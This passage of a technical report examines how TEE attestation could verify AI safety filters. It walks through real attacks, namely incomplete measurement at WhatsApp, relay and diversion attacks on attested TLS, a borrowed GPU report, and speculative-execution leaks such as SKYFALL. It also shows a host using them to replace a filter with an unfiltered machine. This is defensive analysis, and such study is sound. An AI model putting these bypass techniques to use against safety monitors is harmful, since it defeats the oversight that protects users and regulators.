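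On Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, this added less than 11% to the time for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, under a threat model that excludes side channels and physical attacks. A verifier would still need someone to judge whether the training data was suitable or the test was hard enough.

### What the measurement missed at WhatsApp

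These prototypes are small, and their designers chose what to measure. A commercial service has many more parts, and it is easy to leave one out of the measurement. In February 2025, before launching the WhatsApp AI features that run inside TEEs, Meta gave six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. The service protects privacy and does not enforce an AI rule, but its measurement must also cover every part that its guarantee depends on.

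One of the serious issues was that the measurement did not cover a virtual disk supplied by the host. A confidential virtual machine read configuration files and certificates from this disk when it started. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read at startup. Some of these variables can make a program load extra code. A Meta employee with access to the host could have supplied both the setting and the code, and the attestation report would have stayed the same while the added code copied users' messages. In the running example, the added code could have changed every verdict to "acceptable."

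Another issue involved the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. In a virtual machine, the host's hypervisor supplies the tables. Hess and colleagues used one of these programs to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. The measurement didn't change, because it covers the memory that the host loads at launch, and the tables arrive later.

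Model weight files can also contain code. Meta stored its models in a common file format that can include instructions, which the software runs when it opens the file. Meta has since moved to software that does not load this format.

A less severe issue in Meta's system is more worrying for a safety filter than it was for Meta. For private material such as weights and prompts, the system hashed each file's contents, arranged these hashes in order of file name, and hashed the result, but it left out the names themselves. Suppose a folder holds a filter's strict settings in a file named "current" and lenient ones in a file named "old." The host could rename the strict file "archive" and the lenient one "current." The hash would stay the same because the contents would still be in the same order, but the filter would load the lenient settings.

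Hess and colleagues rated this issue low, and Meta left it unresolved. Meta replied that its private files contain no code and that internal controls make the attack less feasible. The first point is reasonable for a privacy service, where the main fear is that added code will leak messages, but it would not be enough for a safety classifier, whose behavior depends on its weights and thresholds. Gloria Z notes a related danger, that two quite different models could share a hash if the hash does not fix the order of the weights.

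The code can also be wrong even when the measurement is complete. Meta's measured software included a program that checked files loaded after launch against a public log. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the program detected the change, printed an error and stopped, but the main service then started anyway. Users could not have detected this failure, because the report correctly showed that the checking program was present. A safety filter could fail the same way if it crashed and the model kept answering. Tests with normal inputs would miss such a fault, so Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends also testing what happens when components misbehave.

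Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before the launch and partly fixed four more. It left the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the problems as gaps in how Meta built and deployed the service, not as flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. That seems right, so a verifier should not assume that the measurement is complete just because a competent company designed it.

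### Measured settings, reproducible builds and public logs

The most direct remedy is to measure the settings too. Meta replaced its bootloader with one that compares the hardware tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement covers that hash. For software that changes often, the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes a loader inside the measured image that checks each package against a list of approved hashes. The user then receives evidence about the packages along with the attestation report.

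Some inputs, such as network addresses, have to come from the host and can't be known in advance, so the software has to treat them as possible attacks. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, and their values can contain only letters, digits and a few symbols. This kind of check depends on the developer correctly listing what might be dangerous. Even when attestation measures a setting such as the filter's threshold, somebody still has to decide whether it is strict enough.

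A second remedy is a reproducible build, which links the source code that people review to the compiled software that attestation measures. Reviewers prefer to work from the source because compiled software is very hard to read. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source with the same tools and get exactly the same file. If the file's hash matches the one in the attestation report, a review of the source also applies to the running software.

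The original WhatsApp images lacked this property. An engineer had compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it on an internal server. Hess and colleagues described how one dishonest engineer could weaken a bootloader security check so slightly that ordinary tests would give the same results, and they thought it highly unlikely that anyone would ever find the change. Meta now builds its software automatically and records what goes into it, which helps its own staff catch tampering. When the fixes were reviewed, however, outsiders still could not reproduce the full images.

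Fully reproducible builds are uncommon. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a build service such as GitHub Actions compiles the source and signs a statement that the resulting file came from that source. The verifier must then also trust the build service.

Even with a perfectly reproducible build, someone still has to read the source carefully. The fault that let WhatsApp's service start after a failed check was in the source code, so rebuilding the software would have reproduced it. A classifier's weights are harder to check because they have no readable source. An attestation of the training process can show which data and program produced the weights, but the only practical way to learn what the classifier blocks is to test it.

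Public logs help outsiders find out which versions a company is running. The company records the hash of each release with a third party, and users' devices refuse to connect to a server whose software is not in the log. A company can still release a harmful version, but not without leaving a record. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency" because it allows malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it later. The risk of discovery deters a company with a reputation to protect, but logging is less useful for enforcing a rule against dangerous uses of AI, because the harm may occur before anyone examines the log.

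The WhatsApp app accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have registered a malicious version in a test log. It also accepted entries of any age, which would have let an engineer bring back an old version with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems. Entries for the main software image now expire after a few weeks, and those for models after some months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

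The log's operator, Cloudflare, still has to be honest. The entries are not linked to one another, so Cloudflare and Meta together could show different histories to different people, who would have to compare every entry to notice. Hess and colleagues suggested including in each entry a hash of the previous one, much as a TEE builds up a measurement. Two people with the same latest entry would then know they had seen the same history. Meta replied that cheating already requires two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would rely less on trusting a third party. Its October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log without this kind of structure.

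A log of hashes is also of limited use to people who cannot see what the hashes stand for. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers, sometimes after a delay of up to about 90 days while suppliers fix security flaws. It keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private, and only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can examine the model weights. If a host kept a safety classifier private the same way, outsiders could see when the classifier changed but not whether the new one blocked less.

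## Tying the report to the right connection and the right GPU

Even a complete measurement of a good filter doesn't show that users are connected to the server that was measured, because a host can relay a report from a compliant server while an unfiltered machine answers users. The usual defense is to tie the report to the encrypted connection, but in 2026 researchers showed that attackers can defeat common versions of this defense. In an AI service, the verifier also has to check the GPU that runs the model, which has its own firmware and signing key.

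### Putting the connection into the report

Most encrypted traffic on the internet uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. A connection begins with an exchange of messages called the handshake:

1. The client sends a random number and the public half of a temporary key.
2. The server replies with the public half of its own temporary key. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't calculate.
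3. The server sends a certificate containing another public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key (the certificate key, for short).
4. Both sides derive the keys for the rest of the conversation from the shared secret and a running hash of the handshake messages.

An ordinary certificate connects a public key to a web address but doesn't show what software the server runs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that putting a service in a confidential virtual machine doesn't determine where the encrypted connection ends. A host could decrypt users' traffic on a separate machine in front of the protected one and pass on only the requests it wanted the filter to see.

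In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, usually inside the certificate. The report has 64 bytes of free space, and the designer has to choose what to put there to tie the report to the connection.

A random number from the client, included in the report, shows only that the report is recent, because a machine with no TEE can forward the number to a genuine one. Including a hash of the server's public key ties the report to the connection if software inside the TEE generated the key pair and never releases the private key, since only the TEE can then sign the handshake. The random number is still needed. Without it, an attacker who extracted the private key from a single session could run a fake server anywhere and show every user the same old report, which Trail of Bits describes as a permanent backdoor.

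Some designs therefore use both. Cocos AI is a platform on which several organizations can run computations on their combined data. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain that it creates a new key pair and a new report for each connection, with this value in the free space:

report data = SHA3-512(server's public key, client's random number)

The client hashes the certificate it received together with the number it sent, and ends the connection if the result differs from the hash in the report. This looks like a complete solution, and several companies independently developed something similar.

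### Diversion to a compromised machine

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led most of the work on how these designs fail. The first problem was that many of them had dropped the ordinary certificate. The TEE signs its own certificate instead, and the client accepts it because it contains the report. In a talk (Usama and Peg, 2026), Sardar explained that the client learns what software is running but not whose machine it is on, because no outside authority vouches for the server's identity and the measurement doesn't include the server's name.

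*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a "diversion attack" on two protocols for attested TLS, Intel's and one proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under both, an attacker could redirect a connection to any server in the world that ran the same software in a TEE. This does little harm if the other server's TEE is sound, because the same filter runs there, but the client has no protection if that TEE has been broken.

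According to *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), the attacker needs control of the network (the ability to read, block, alter and redirect messages) and the attestation key of any one machine, anywhere. With that key, the attacker can sign a report containing the approved measurement, the client's random number and the attacker's own public key. The attack works even if nothing is wrong with the victim's server.

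Adding an ordinary certificate back makes diversion harder for outsiders. It helps much less in the running example, because the host is the suspect and can obtain a certificate in its own name for any machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has the same limitation. It proposes having an organization vouch that a machine belongs to it, which keeps connections away from machines where strangers could tamper with the hardware, but only if the organization is honest.

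A list of particular chips would help more, if someone the verifier trusts has inspected the machines that contain them. Apple's ledger of the Google servers it uses is such a list. Meta publishes the certificates of its servers' AMD attestation keys in the same log as its software, so a phone that enforced the list could reject a key stolen from anyone else's chip. Participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how, in general, a client would get trustworthy chip identifiers.

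### Seven ways to bind a report

Fixing diversion leaves a second problem, the relay attack, in which the report comes from a genuine, uncompromised TEE but the connection ends somewhere else. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied it with ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical description of a protocol and searches for any sequence of messages that would break a stated property. ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's logic. The property here was:

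if a client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and a server produced that report on a connection with secret y, then x = y

They tested seven values that a designer could put in the report during the handshake, and none of them guaranteed this.

| Value in the report | What a relay attack takes | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from the client's first TLS message | Forwarding messages | Meta's service, as first analyzed |
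| Separate random number for attestation | Forwarding messages | None named |
| Value calculated from the client's first message (the "early exporter") | Forwarding messages | None named |
| Server's public key | The certificate key | None named |
| Separate random number and early exporter | Forwarding messages | None named |
| Separate random number and server's public key | The certificate key | Cocos AI, Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design |
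| Separate random number, early exporter and server's public key | The certificate key | An early IETF draft |

The middle column matters because the host can relay a report without stealing any secret if the report contains only values that the client sent.

Where the report includes the server's public key, the host has more to do:

1. It passes the client's first message to the genuine TEE, which creates a key pair and returns a certificate with a valid report.
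2. It extracts the certificate key from the TEE.
3. It agrees a shared secret with the client using a temporary key of its own, presents the TEE's certificate, and signs the handshake with the stolen certificate key.

Every check passes, and the client sends its requests to a machine outside the TEE.

The host could get the certificate key through a side channel or a bug in the code, or because the system's operators supply the key from outside the TEE. It could also guess the key if the software generated it from predictable random numbers. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return predictable values while signaling success. The paper does not show that this exposed a key in any attested TLS product. But a report on a guessable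 key would still be valid, because the chip signs the public key without checking how the software generated it.

Researchers disagree about how serious an attack is if it depends on stealing a key from a TEE. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding about their product, but point out that the protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE, so an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. *TEE Anchor* also rates designs that sign the server's certificate as robust, and those that sign only a random number as weak. Sardar and his co-authors reply that if the connection's security depends entirely on the key staying secret, attestation has added little to it.

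The defenders' case is reasonable for a privacy service, because a host that can read keys out of protected memory can probably read users' messages there too, and so gains little from the relay. The attack matters more when the protected code enforces a rule. Reading the filter's memory doesn't turn the filter off, but a host that reads one key can pass off an unfiltered machine as the filtered one without changing any of the measured code.

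### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026, and three days later the flaw was listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697. It affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the software tied the report to the temporary certificate key but not to the TLS connection, so anyone with the key could relay the session.

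The entry has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In their later paper, Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for several attacks on the chips, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score, and one of those, TEE.fail, extracts the sort of secret that the relay attack needs.

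Other vendors took longer. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group shelved its prototype, and the IETF draft it implemented was withdrawn. Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, acknowledged the relay attack a few days later. Privasys published its advisories in September and moved to a different design the next day. In August, Cocos AI disclosed a more basic mistake on AMD machines. Its client could accept a report whose free space was empty or missing, which removes the binding entirely, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

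As of September, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable. Meta's October 2026 white paper describes a report that covers both a random number from the phone and the server's public key. Meta says that matching the key binds the report to the session, but this step is in dispute. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack when it reviewed Meta's system, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the review didn't use formal methods. Careful reviewers can miss this sort of flaw because each check in the code does what its programmer intended.

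### Attesting after the handshake

The seven methods fail for a structural reason. The user needs a report tied to the key that encrypts their requests, but both sides derive that key from a hash of the handshake messages, one of which contains the report. The report would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet propose changing the server's signature to tie the report to an earlier key, the one that protects the rest of the handshake. They think no design can do better from inside the handshake alone.

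The alternative is to finish an ordinary TLS handshake and attest afterwards. Both sides then share the final keys and can derive from them a value unique to the connection. The client requests a report, and the server returns one tied to that value. If the host relays the request to a compliant server, the report will be tied to the compliant server's connection, and the client will reject it. Sardar, presenting as Usama and Tiru (2026), argues that this approach is also simpler, because it leaves the TLS handshake unchanged and uses connection-binding methods that researchers have already formally verified. The client must not send anything sensitive until the report arrives.

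The IETF set up a working group called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport, or SEAT, to write a standard. In a talk in April, Sardar (2026) described it as the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis. By September the group had not settled whether attestation should happen during or after the handshake. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists new versions of two rival drafts, one for each approach, dated one day apart. Sardar helped write the draft for attesting after the handshake, so he isn't a neutral judge. In April he knew of no attack on that approach, but the formal proof of its security was unfinished.

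*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) stresses that the research broke a protocol and not the chips, and proposes a different remedy. The owner attests each TEE first, gives a secret only to those that pass, and uses the secret to set up connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this competing design. The developer in the running example does something similar by withholding the key to the weights. This approach stops a machine that cannot attest, but a machine with a stolen attestation key would pass the check and receive the secret, so diversion is still possible, contrary to Van Lare's claim.

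These repairs protect only connections that someone checks. If a regulator's client attests its own connection perfectly, the regulator learns which machine answered it, but the host could still send ordinary users to other machines. Meta has a partial solution, built for privacy, in which a third party relays each request so that Meta can't tell who sent it or steer a chosen user to a chosen machine. Such a relay would also stop a host from treating inspectors differently, provided that every user's software also asks for a report. Otherwise the host could identify inspectors by their requests for one. Another option is to bind the report to each answer, as Jin and colleagues did, so that users could pass suspicious answers to the regulator along with the signed evidence.

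### Extending attestation to the GPU

The attestation report described so far covers the confidential virtual machine, which runs on the main processor. The model runs on a GPU that the host has attached, and the processor's measurement doesn't cover that GPU. A GPU with altered firmware could copy the weights as they arrived. If the classifier also ran on the GPU, the GPU could return "acceptable" for every request.

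NVIDIA's confidential mode makes the GPU a TEE as well, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Circuitry built into the chip checks that the firmware is authentic before the operating system can communicate with the GPU. According to Red Hat (2026), this is meant to detect tampering by the device's owner, and the newer Blackwell generation works the same way. The GPU also measures its firmware and state as it starts, and signs the measurements in its own report. In confidential mode, it locks debugging ports and performance counters that the host could use to learn about the data.

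Meta's white paper describes how a virtual machine checks its GPU. Meta downloads the expected measurements from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the virtual machine at startup. The virtual machine requests the GPU's signed report, checks it, and compares its measurements with the expected ones. It also accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centers. If any check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which carries all traffic between the two over the host's wiring.

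The phone at the other end relies on the measured software to have done this properly. A verifier who would rather check both reports can use a joint service, such as the one from Intel (2026), which examines a confidential virtual machine together with its NVIDIA H100 or Blackwell B200 GPUs and issues a token with the result. Census Labs tested this kind of joint check on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s, using verification services from both manufacturers. These services are convenient, but the verifier must trust the manufacturers to judge the evidence as well as to make the chips.

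Outsiders can't examine much of what the GPU's report attests to. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They had to piece together how it starts up and which parts of the chip enforce its protections, then tested whether data stayed protected on each route between the processor and the GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

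The GPU's measurement is weaker evidence than a measurement of open software, which a verifier can rebuild to check the hash. The expected hash for proprietary GPU firmware comes from NVIDIA, so a match shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's but doesn't let anyone else review what it does.

### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a computer could pass NVIDIA's attestation while its AI workload ran with no TEE protection. They had already extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor, but they still needed a GPU report and had no key that could forge one.

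*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs did not tie their attestation reports to the particular virtual machine using them. An attacker could therefore present a valid report from a GPU they controlled as coming from the GPU doing the work, without having to forge one.

In the running example, the host could carry out this deception by setting up an ordinary server with no filter and keeping a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode somewhere else. When the developer sends a random number, the host passes it to the genuine GPU and gets back a signed report with correct firmware measurements. The host then uses the stolen Intel key to sign a processor report with the approved measurement. The developer finds both reports valid and releases the key for the weights to a server that has no TEE on either its processor or its GPU.

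The GPU's report accurately described a real GPU in the right mode with the right firmware. The developer was wrong only about which computer that GPU was in.

The trick should be much harder when the processor's report is genuine, because the measured software in the virtual machine links the two reports. It requests the GPU's report and then sends data only over its encrypted channel to the GPU. If the host can forge the processor's report, the verifier has no reason to think that this software is running or that the two reports are linked.

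NVIDIA could close part of the gap by having the GPU sign something unique to the virtual machine it serves. The host would then need a genuine GPU for each fake server, whereas now one GPU might supply reports for many. This would not restore the guarantee, because a secure GPU can't make up for a broken TEE on the main processor. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) notes that the GPU relies on that TEE to protect its driver and the software that uses it. Prompts, verdicts and weights all pass through the processor's memory before they reach the GPU. If the host can read that memory, encrypting the channel to the GPU doesn't keep the data from the host. The code that sends each request to the classifier and acts on its verdict also normally runs on the processor.

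### Several GPUs and several servers

Large models often need more than one GPU. A server with eight GPUs produces nine reports, one from each GPU and one from the processor, and the verifier has to confirm that all nine describe parts of the same machine. The switches that connect the GPUs also run firmware, and Meta's virtual machines accept only approved versions of it. On Hopper, the NVLink connections between GPUs are unencrypted, so somebody could tap the data moving between them even if all nine reports were valid.

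Services also spread their work over several servers. In Meta's system, a phone connects to a front-end virtual machine, which forwards the request to others that run the models. The phone checks only the front end, which checks the other machines using the same kind of attested connection. To stop the front end from applying outdated standards, the phone sends the minimum firmware versions it will accept, and the front end uses those or its own, whichever are stricter.

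This design is sensible, but each internal connection then needs a sound binding too. Suppose the classifier in the running example is on its own server, and the front end sends it each request to classify. If the host can relay the classifier's report, it can substitute its own machine for the classifier and return "acceptable" every time, even though the user's connection to the front end is still secure and correctly attested.

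## Speculative execution and other side channels that leak protected secrets

The relay attacks on attested TLS require a private key from inside a TEE, and the borrowed GPU report was useful only to someone who already had an Intel attestation key. Researchers have extracted both kinds of key using only software running on the server. Their attacks break run-time isolation, but most of them only read memory and leave the safety filter running. A leak's effect on enforcement depends on which secret it exposes.

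### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor can run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from the memory chips. To avoid waiting when a decision depends on a value it doesn't have yet, it predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, it throws away the results and goes back to the decision. This discarded work is called transient execution.

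The processor undoes the effects on the program's own data but not those on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading a value from the cache takes around a nanosecond, while reading it from the memory chips takes closer to a hundred. A program can measure that difference to work out what the processor has recently accessed.

Suppose a program looks up entries in a table for anyone who asks, after checking that the requested entry exists. It then uses the entry, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 shared memory locations to read next. A secret lies in memory just past the end of the table. An attacker can get one byte of it as follows:

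1. The attacker removes all 256 shared locations from the cache.
2. The attacker requests valid entries many times, until the processor predicts that the check will pass.
3. The attacker requests an entry past the end of the table. Before the check finishes, the processor works ahead, reads the secret byte (say it is 83) and loads location 83.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the byte. Location 83 stays in the cache.
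5. The attacker times a read of each location. Only number 83 comes back quickly, so the secret byte is 83.

The attacker then repeats this for the next byte. *EVAX* (2026), a proposal for a more secure processor design, describes the same phases in Spectre, the best-known attack of this type. Meltdown, published at the same time, works without a wrong prediction. Some processors passed on data that a program was not allowed to read before raising the error, which left enough time to encode the data in the cache's state.

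The TEE's memory encryption doesn't stop transient execution attacks, because it protects data only outside the processor. The caches inside the processor hold unencrypted data. Only the processor's checks protect it, and transient execution can run ahead of them.

### Why a malicious host is a stronger attacker

An ordinary attacker, such as another customer renting a virtual machine on the same server, has to hope that the victim's code runs on the same core at the right moment, and other programs add noise to every measurement. A host decides what runs on each core and when, so it can run its attack code immediately after the victim, keep everything else off the core, and restart the victim as often as it likes.

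The host also controls the page tables, which translate software's addresses into physical memory locations. If the host marks a page as absent, the virtual machine stops the next time it touches that page, and the host learns which page it was. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice about a research tool for Intel TDX, describes how the tool tracks a protected virtual machine's memory accesses by page and by cache line. On these processors a page is usually 4,096 bytes and a cache line 64, so the host sees roughly which memory the software is using at each moment, but not the data itself.

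Interrupts are the third advantage. These signals make a processor stop what it is doing and handle something else, and SecurityWeek notes that hypervisors still control some of them under both SEV-SNP and TDX. A host can set a timer to interrupt a virtual machine after every single instruction and take a measurement each time. (ETH Zurich researchers went further and used interrupts to take over protected virtual machines, which is an attack on execution and not a leak.)

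A host that controls the hypervisor can also leave out some of the defenses. For example, AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), which covers a group of flaws in AMD processors, requires new microcode and updates to both the operating system and the hypervisor. This is reasonable when the host is honest and only the other customers are suspect. But a verifier who suspects the host can rely only on fixes in the microcode, whose version appears in the attestation report, and on fixes in the measured software.

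Even measured software may depend on the host for its defenses. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), a patched operating system on Google's cloud can turn on its defenses only after Google updates the processor description it gives each virtual machine. A malicious host could try to withhold the updated description, so it is safer to write enforcement code that won't start without the defenses.

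### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Foreshadow, published by Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues in August 2018, was the first attack to turn a leak into forged attestation reports. Meltdown had failed against SGX because reading an enclave's memory from outside returns a dummy value and raises no error, so the attacker has no delayed error to exploit. Foreshadow used the attacker's control of the page tables to mark the enclave's page as absent. An affected Intel processor should have stopped at that point, but it worked ahead using the physical address left in the page table. If the L1 cache (the one closest to the core) held data for that address, the processor passed the data on without checking whether it belonged to an enclave.

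They used this to read Intel's Quoting Enclave and obtain the key that signs attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any software, whether or not it ran in an enclave. To protect customers' privacy, Intel's signing scheme at the time also hid which processor had signed a report, so verifiers could not easily tell one machine's forgeries from other machines' genuine reports.

Intel changed its microcode to clear the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. This does not stop a program that runs alongside the enclave on the same core through hyperthreading, so Intel also let verifiers see whether hyperthreading was on. It issued new attestation keys to updated machines and fixed the flaw in the hardware of later processors.

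These fixes held for less than a year. In 2019 several teams found that data also leaks from small buffers that values pass through as they move between the processor's caches. *ZombieLoad* (2019) showed that attackers could read data another program was using on the same core, including data inside SGX enclaves. RIDL, another 2019 attack, got past every defense then deployed against Spectre, Meltdown and Foreshadow, according to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020). At first, attackers couldn't choose what to read and had to search through whatever data was passing through the buffers. In 2020 CacheOut let them choose by forcing specific data out of the L1 cache and through the leaky buffers.

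SGAxe, by van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues (2020), applied CacheOut to the Quoting Enclave. The enclave stores its attestation key encrypted on disk, so the researchers extracted the decryption key and used it to recover the attestation key. The machines they attacked had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation service accepted them as secure. Intel again released new microcode and replaced the keys. In 2022, another group extracted Intel attestation keys using ÆPIC Leak, a processor bug that does not depend on speculative execution.

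This history also matters for TDX, because Intel still signs TDX reports in an SGX enclave. If a leak exposes enclaves on a current server, an attacker could forge reports for confidential virtual machines, even if the leak doesn't expose the virtual machines themselves.

### Patches that were incomplete

Researchers have kept finding leaks since then, many in the gaps between earlier fixes. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, combined the flaw behind Foreshadow with a weak form of Spectre that vendors had not considered dangerous on its own. The combined attack worked in public clouds, where it put customers' data at direct risk on Google's service and weakened security on Amazon's without directly exposing customers' data.

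In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps systematically. Their tool runs randomly generated programs on a real processor with different secret inputs and records which traces change. It then reports any leaks not covered by a model of those already known. Over 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, it rediscovered every known type of leak that their setup could produce and found four new ones, with two false alarms. One of the new leaks exposed cached data from one virtual machine to another.

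This is more convincing than the usual test of a fix, which is to check that the published attack no longer works. But random testing can still miss leaks, and this campaign did not test confidential virtual machines. Oleksenko and colleagues attribute incomplete patches to vendors releasing them piecemeal, with some fixes in hardware, some in the operating system, and some leaks left alone because a fix would slow the system too much.

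They reported their findings in June 2024, and AMD published the resulting Transient Scheduler Attacks in July 2025. AMD said then that its newest generation, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to the two main flaws. In November 2026 it reversed this and announced a third flaw. According to The Hacker News, the third flaw may let an attacker infer data in the L1 cache. Google rates the issue as medium severity and had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, so an attacker has to run code inside the victim's virtual machine.

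Jin and colleagues' system loads a developer's private agent next to the public safety filter meant to control it. If such an agent could run its own code on an affected chip, it might infer the filter's secrets. Patching the operating system inside the virtual machine prevents this but changes the measurement, so verifiers also need a new expected value.

Researchers are still finding new Spectre attacks. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a variant that VUSec disclosed in September, aimed at software that compiles code while it runs, such as web browsers and parts of the operating system's kernel. A month earlier, The Hacker News (2026) covered an attack from MIT in which well-timed interrupts undo one of AMD's speculation defenses. A kernel update fixes the flaw. Neither attack targeted a TEE, but confidential virtual machines run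 ordinary operating systems, which rely on the same defenses.

### SKYFALL

The most serious recent leak from AMD's confidential virtual machines is SKYFALL, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026. It lets a malicious hypervisor recover data from inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671.

The flaw involves how AMD's processors find data in the L1 data cache. The cache is divided into sets, each with several slots called ways. The address of a piece of data determines its set, but the data could be in any way of that set. Checking every way on each access would be slow, so the processor predicts the way from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address. It then compares the full address and corrects a wrong prediction.

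Two different addresses can have the same micro-tag. If an attacker reads an address whose micro-tag matches that of some secret data, the processor may briefly select the secret. One of the original Transient Scheduler Attacks exploits this. The processor prevents the attacker from getting the secret out through the cache, the method used in the Spectre example. But the secret slightly changes how long the following instructions take, and the attacker can time them.

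Earlier attacks used micro-tags calculated from virtual addresses, the kind that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that AMD's processors also calculate micro-tags from physical addresses and from addresses that only the processor uses internally. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose micro-tag collides with that of data no program can address.

A collision is useful only if the secret is still in the cache, and AMD's earlier fixes were supposed to clear it. The researchers found a case the fixes did not cover. When a hypervisor starts or resumes a virtual machine, the processor loads the machine's saved state, including the contents of its registers, which hold the values being worked on. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that if the hypervisor deliberately makes the start fail, part of this state is already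 in the cache, and the processor skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor can then read what remains.

In this way the team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. To get the key, they modified the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real host couldn't do without changing the measurement. The researchers say a host could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a virtual machine one instruction at a time, and stop when the key appears. This is plausible, since other teams have used such stepping successfully against SEV-SNP, but the team did not demonstrate a complete attack that recovers the key from an unmodified virtual machine.

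SKYFALL can also read part of a virtual machine's memory. The team also used it to read decrypted AMD microcode updates and the memory of System Management Mode, a part of the firmware hidden even from the hypervisor. Decrypted microcode contains no customer secrets, but it lets researchers and attackers study code that AMD keeps private.

AMD lists corrected microcode dated August 12, 2026, three months before the announcement. It planned to send server manufacturers the firmware package for SKYFALL in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers have to get the update from their server's manufacturer, so in the running example the suspect installs the fix. The developer can still require the fix by raising the minimum version it accepts.

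### Ciphertext, performance counters and single-stepping

Some side channels do not need transient execution, because the host can learn enough from the normal operation of the hardware.

AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can't decrypt it, but can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. In CipherLeaks (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues used this to recover private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though the relevant code was written to be constant-time, meaning that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key. AMD first changed how the processor encrypts saved registers. Its Zen 5 chips offer a fuller fix called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone who taps the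 wires to the memory chips.

Performance counters count processor events, such as branches and multiplications, to help engineers find out why software is slow. In CounterSEVeillance (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found that the hypervisor could read counts for 228 kinds of event inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. By reading the counters after each instruction, they could tell which way the program went at every branch. They recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in less than eight minutes. AMD addresses this on Zen 5 by giving each virtual machine its own protected counters.

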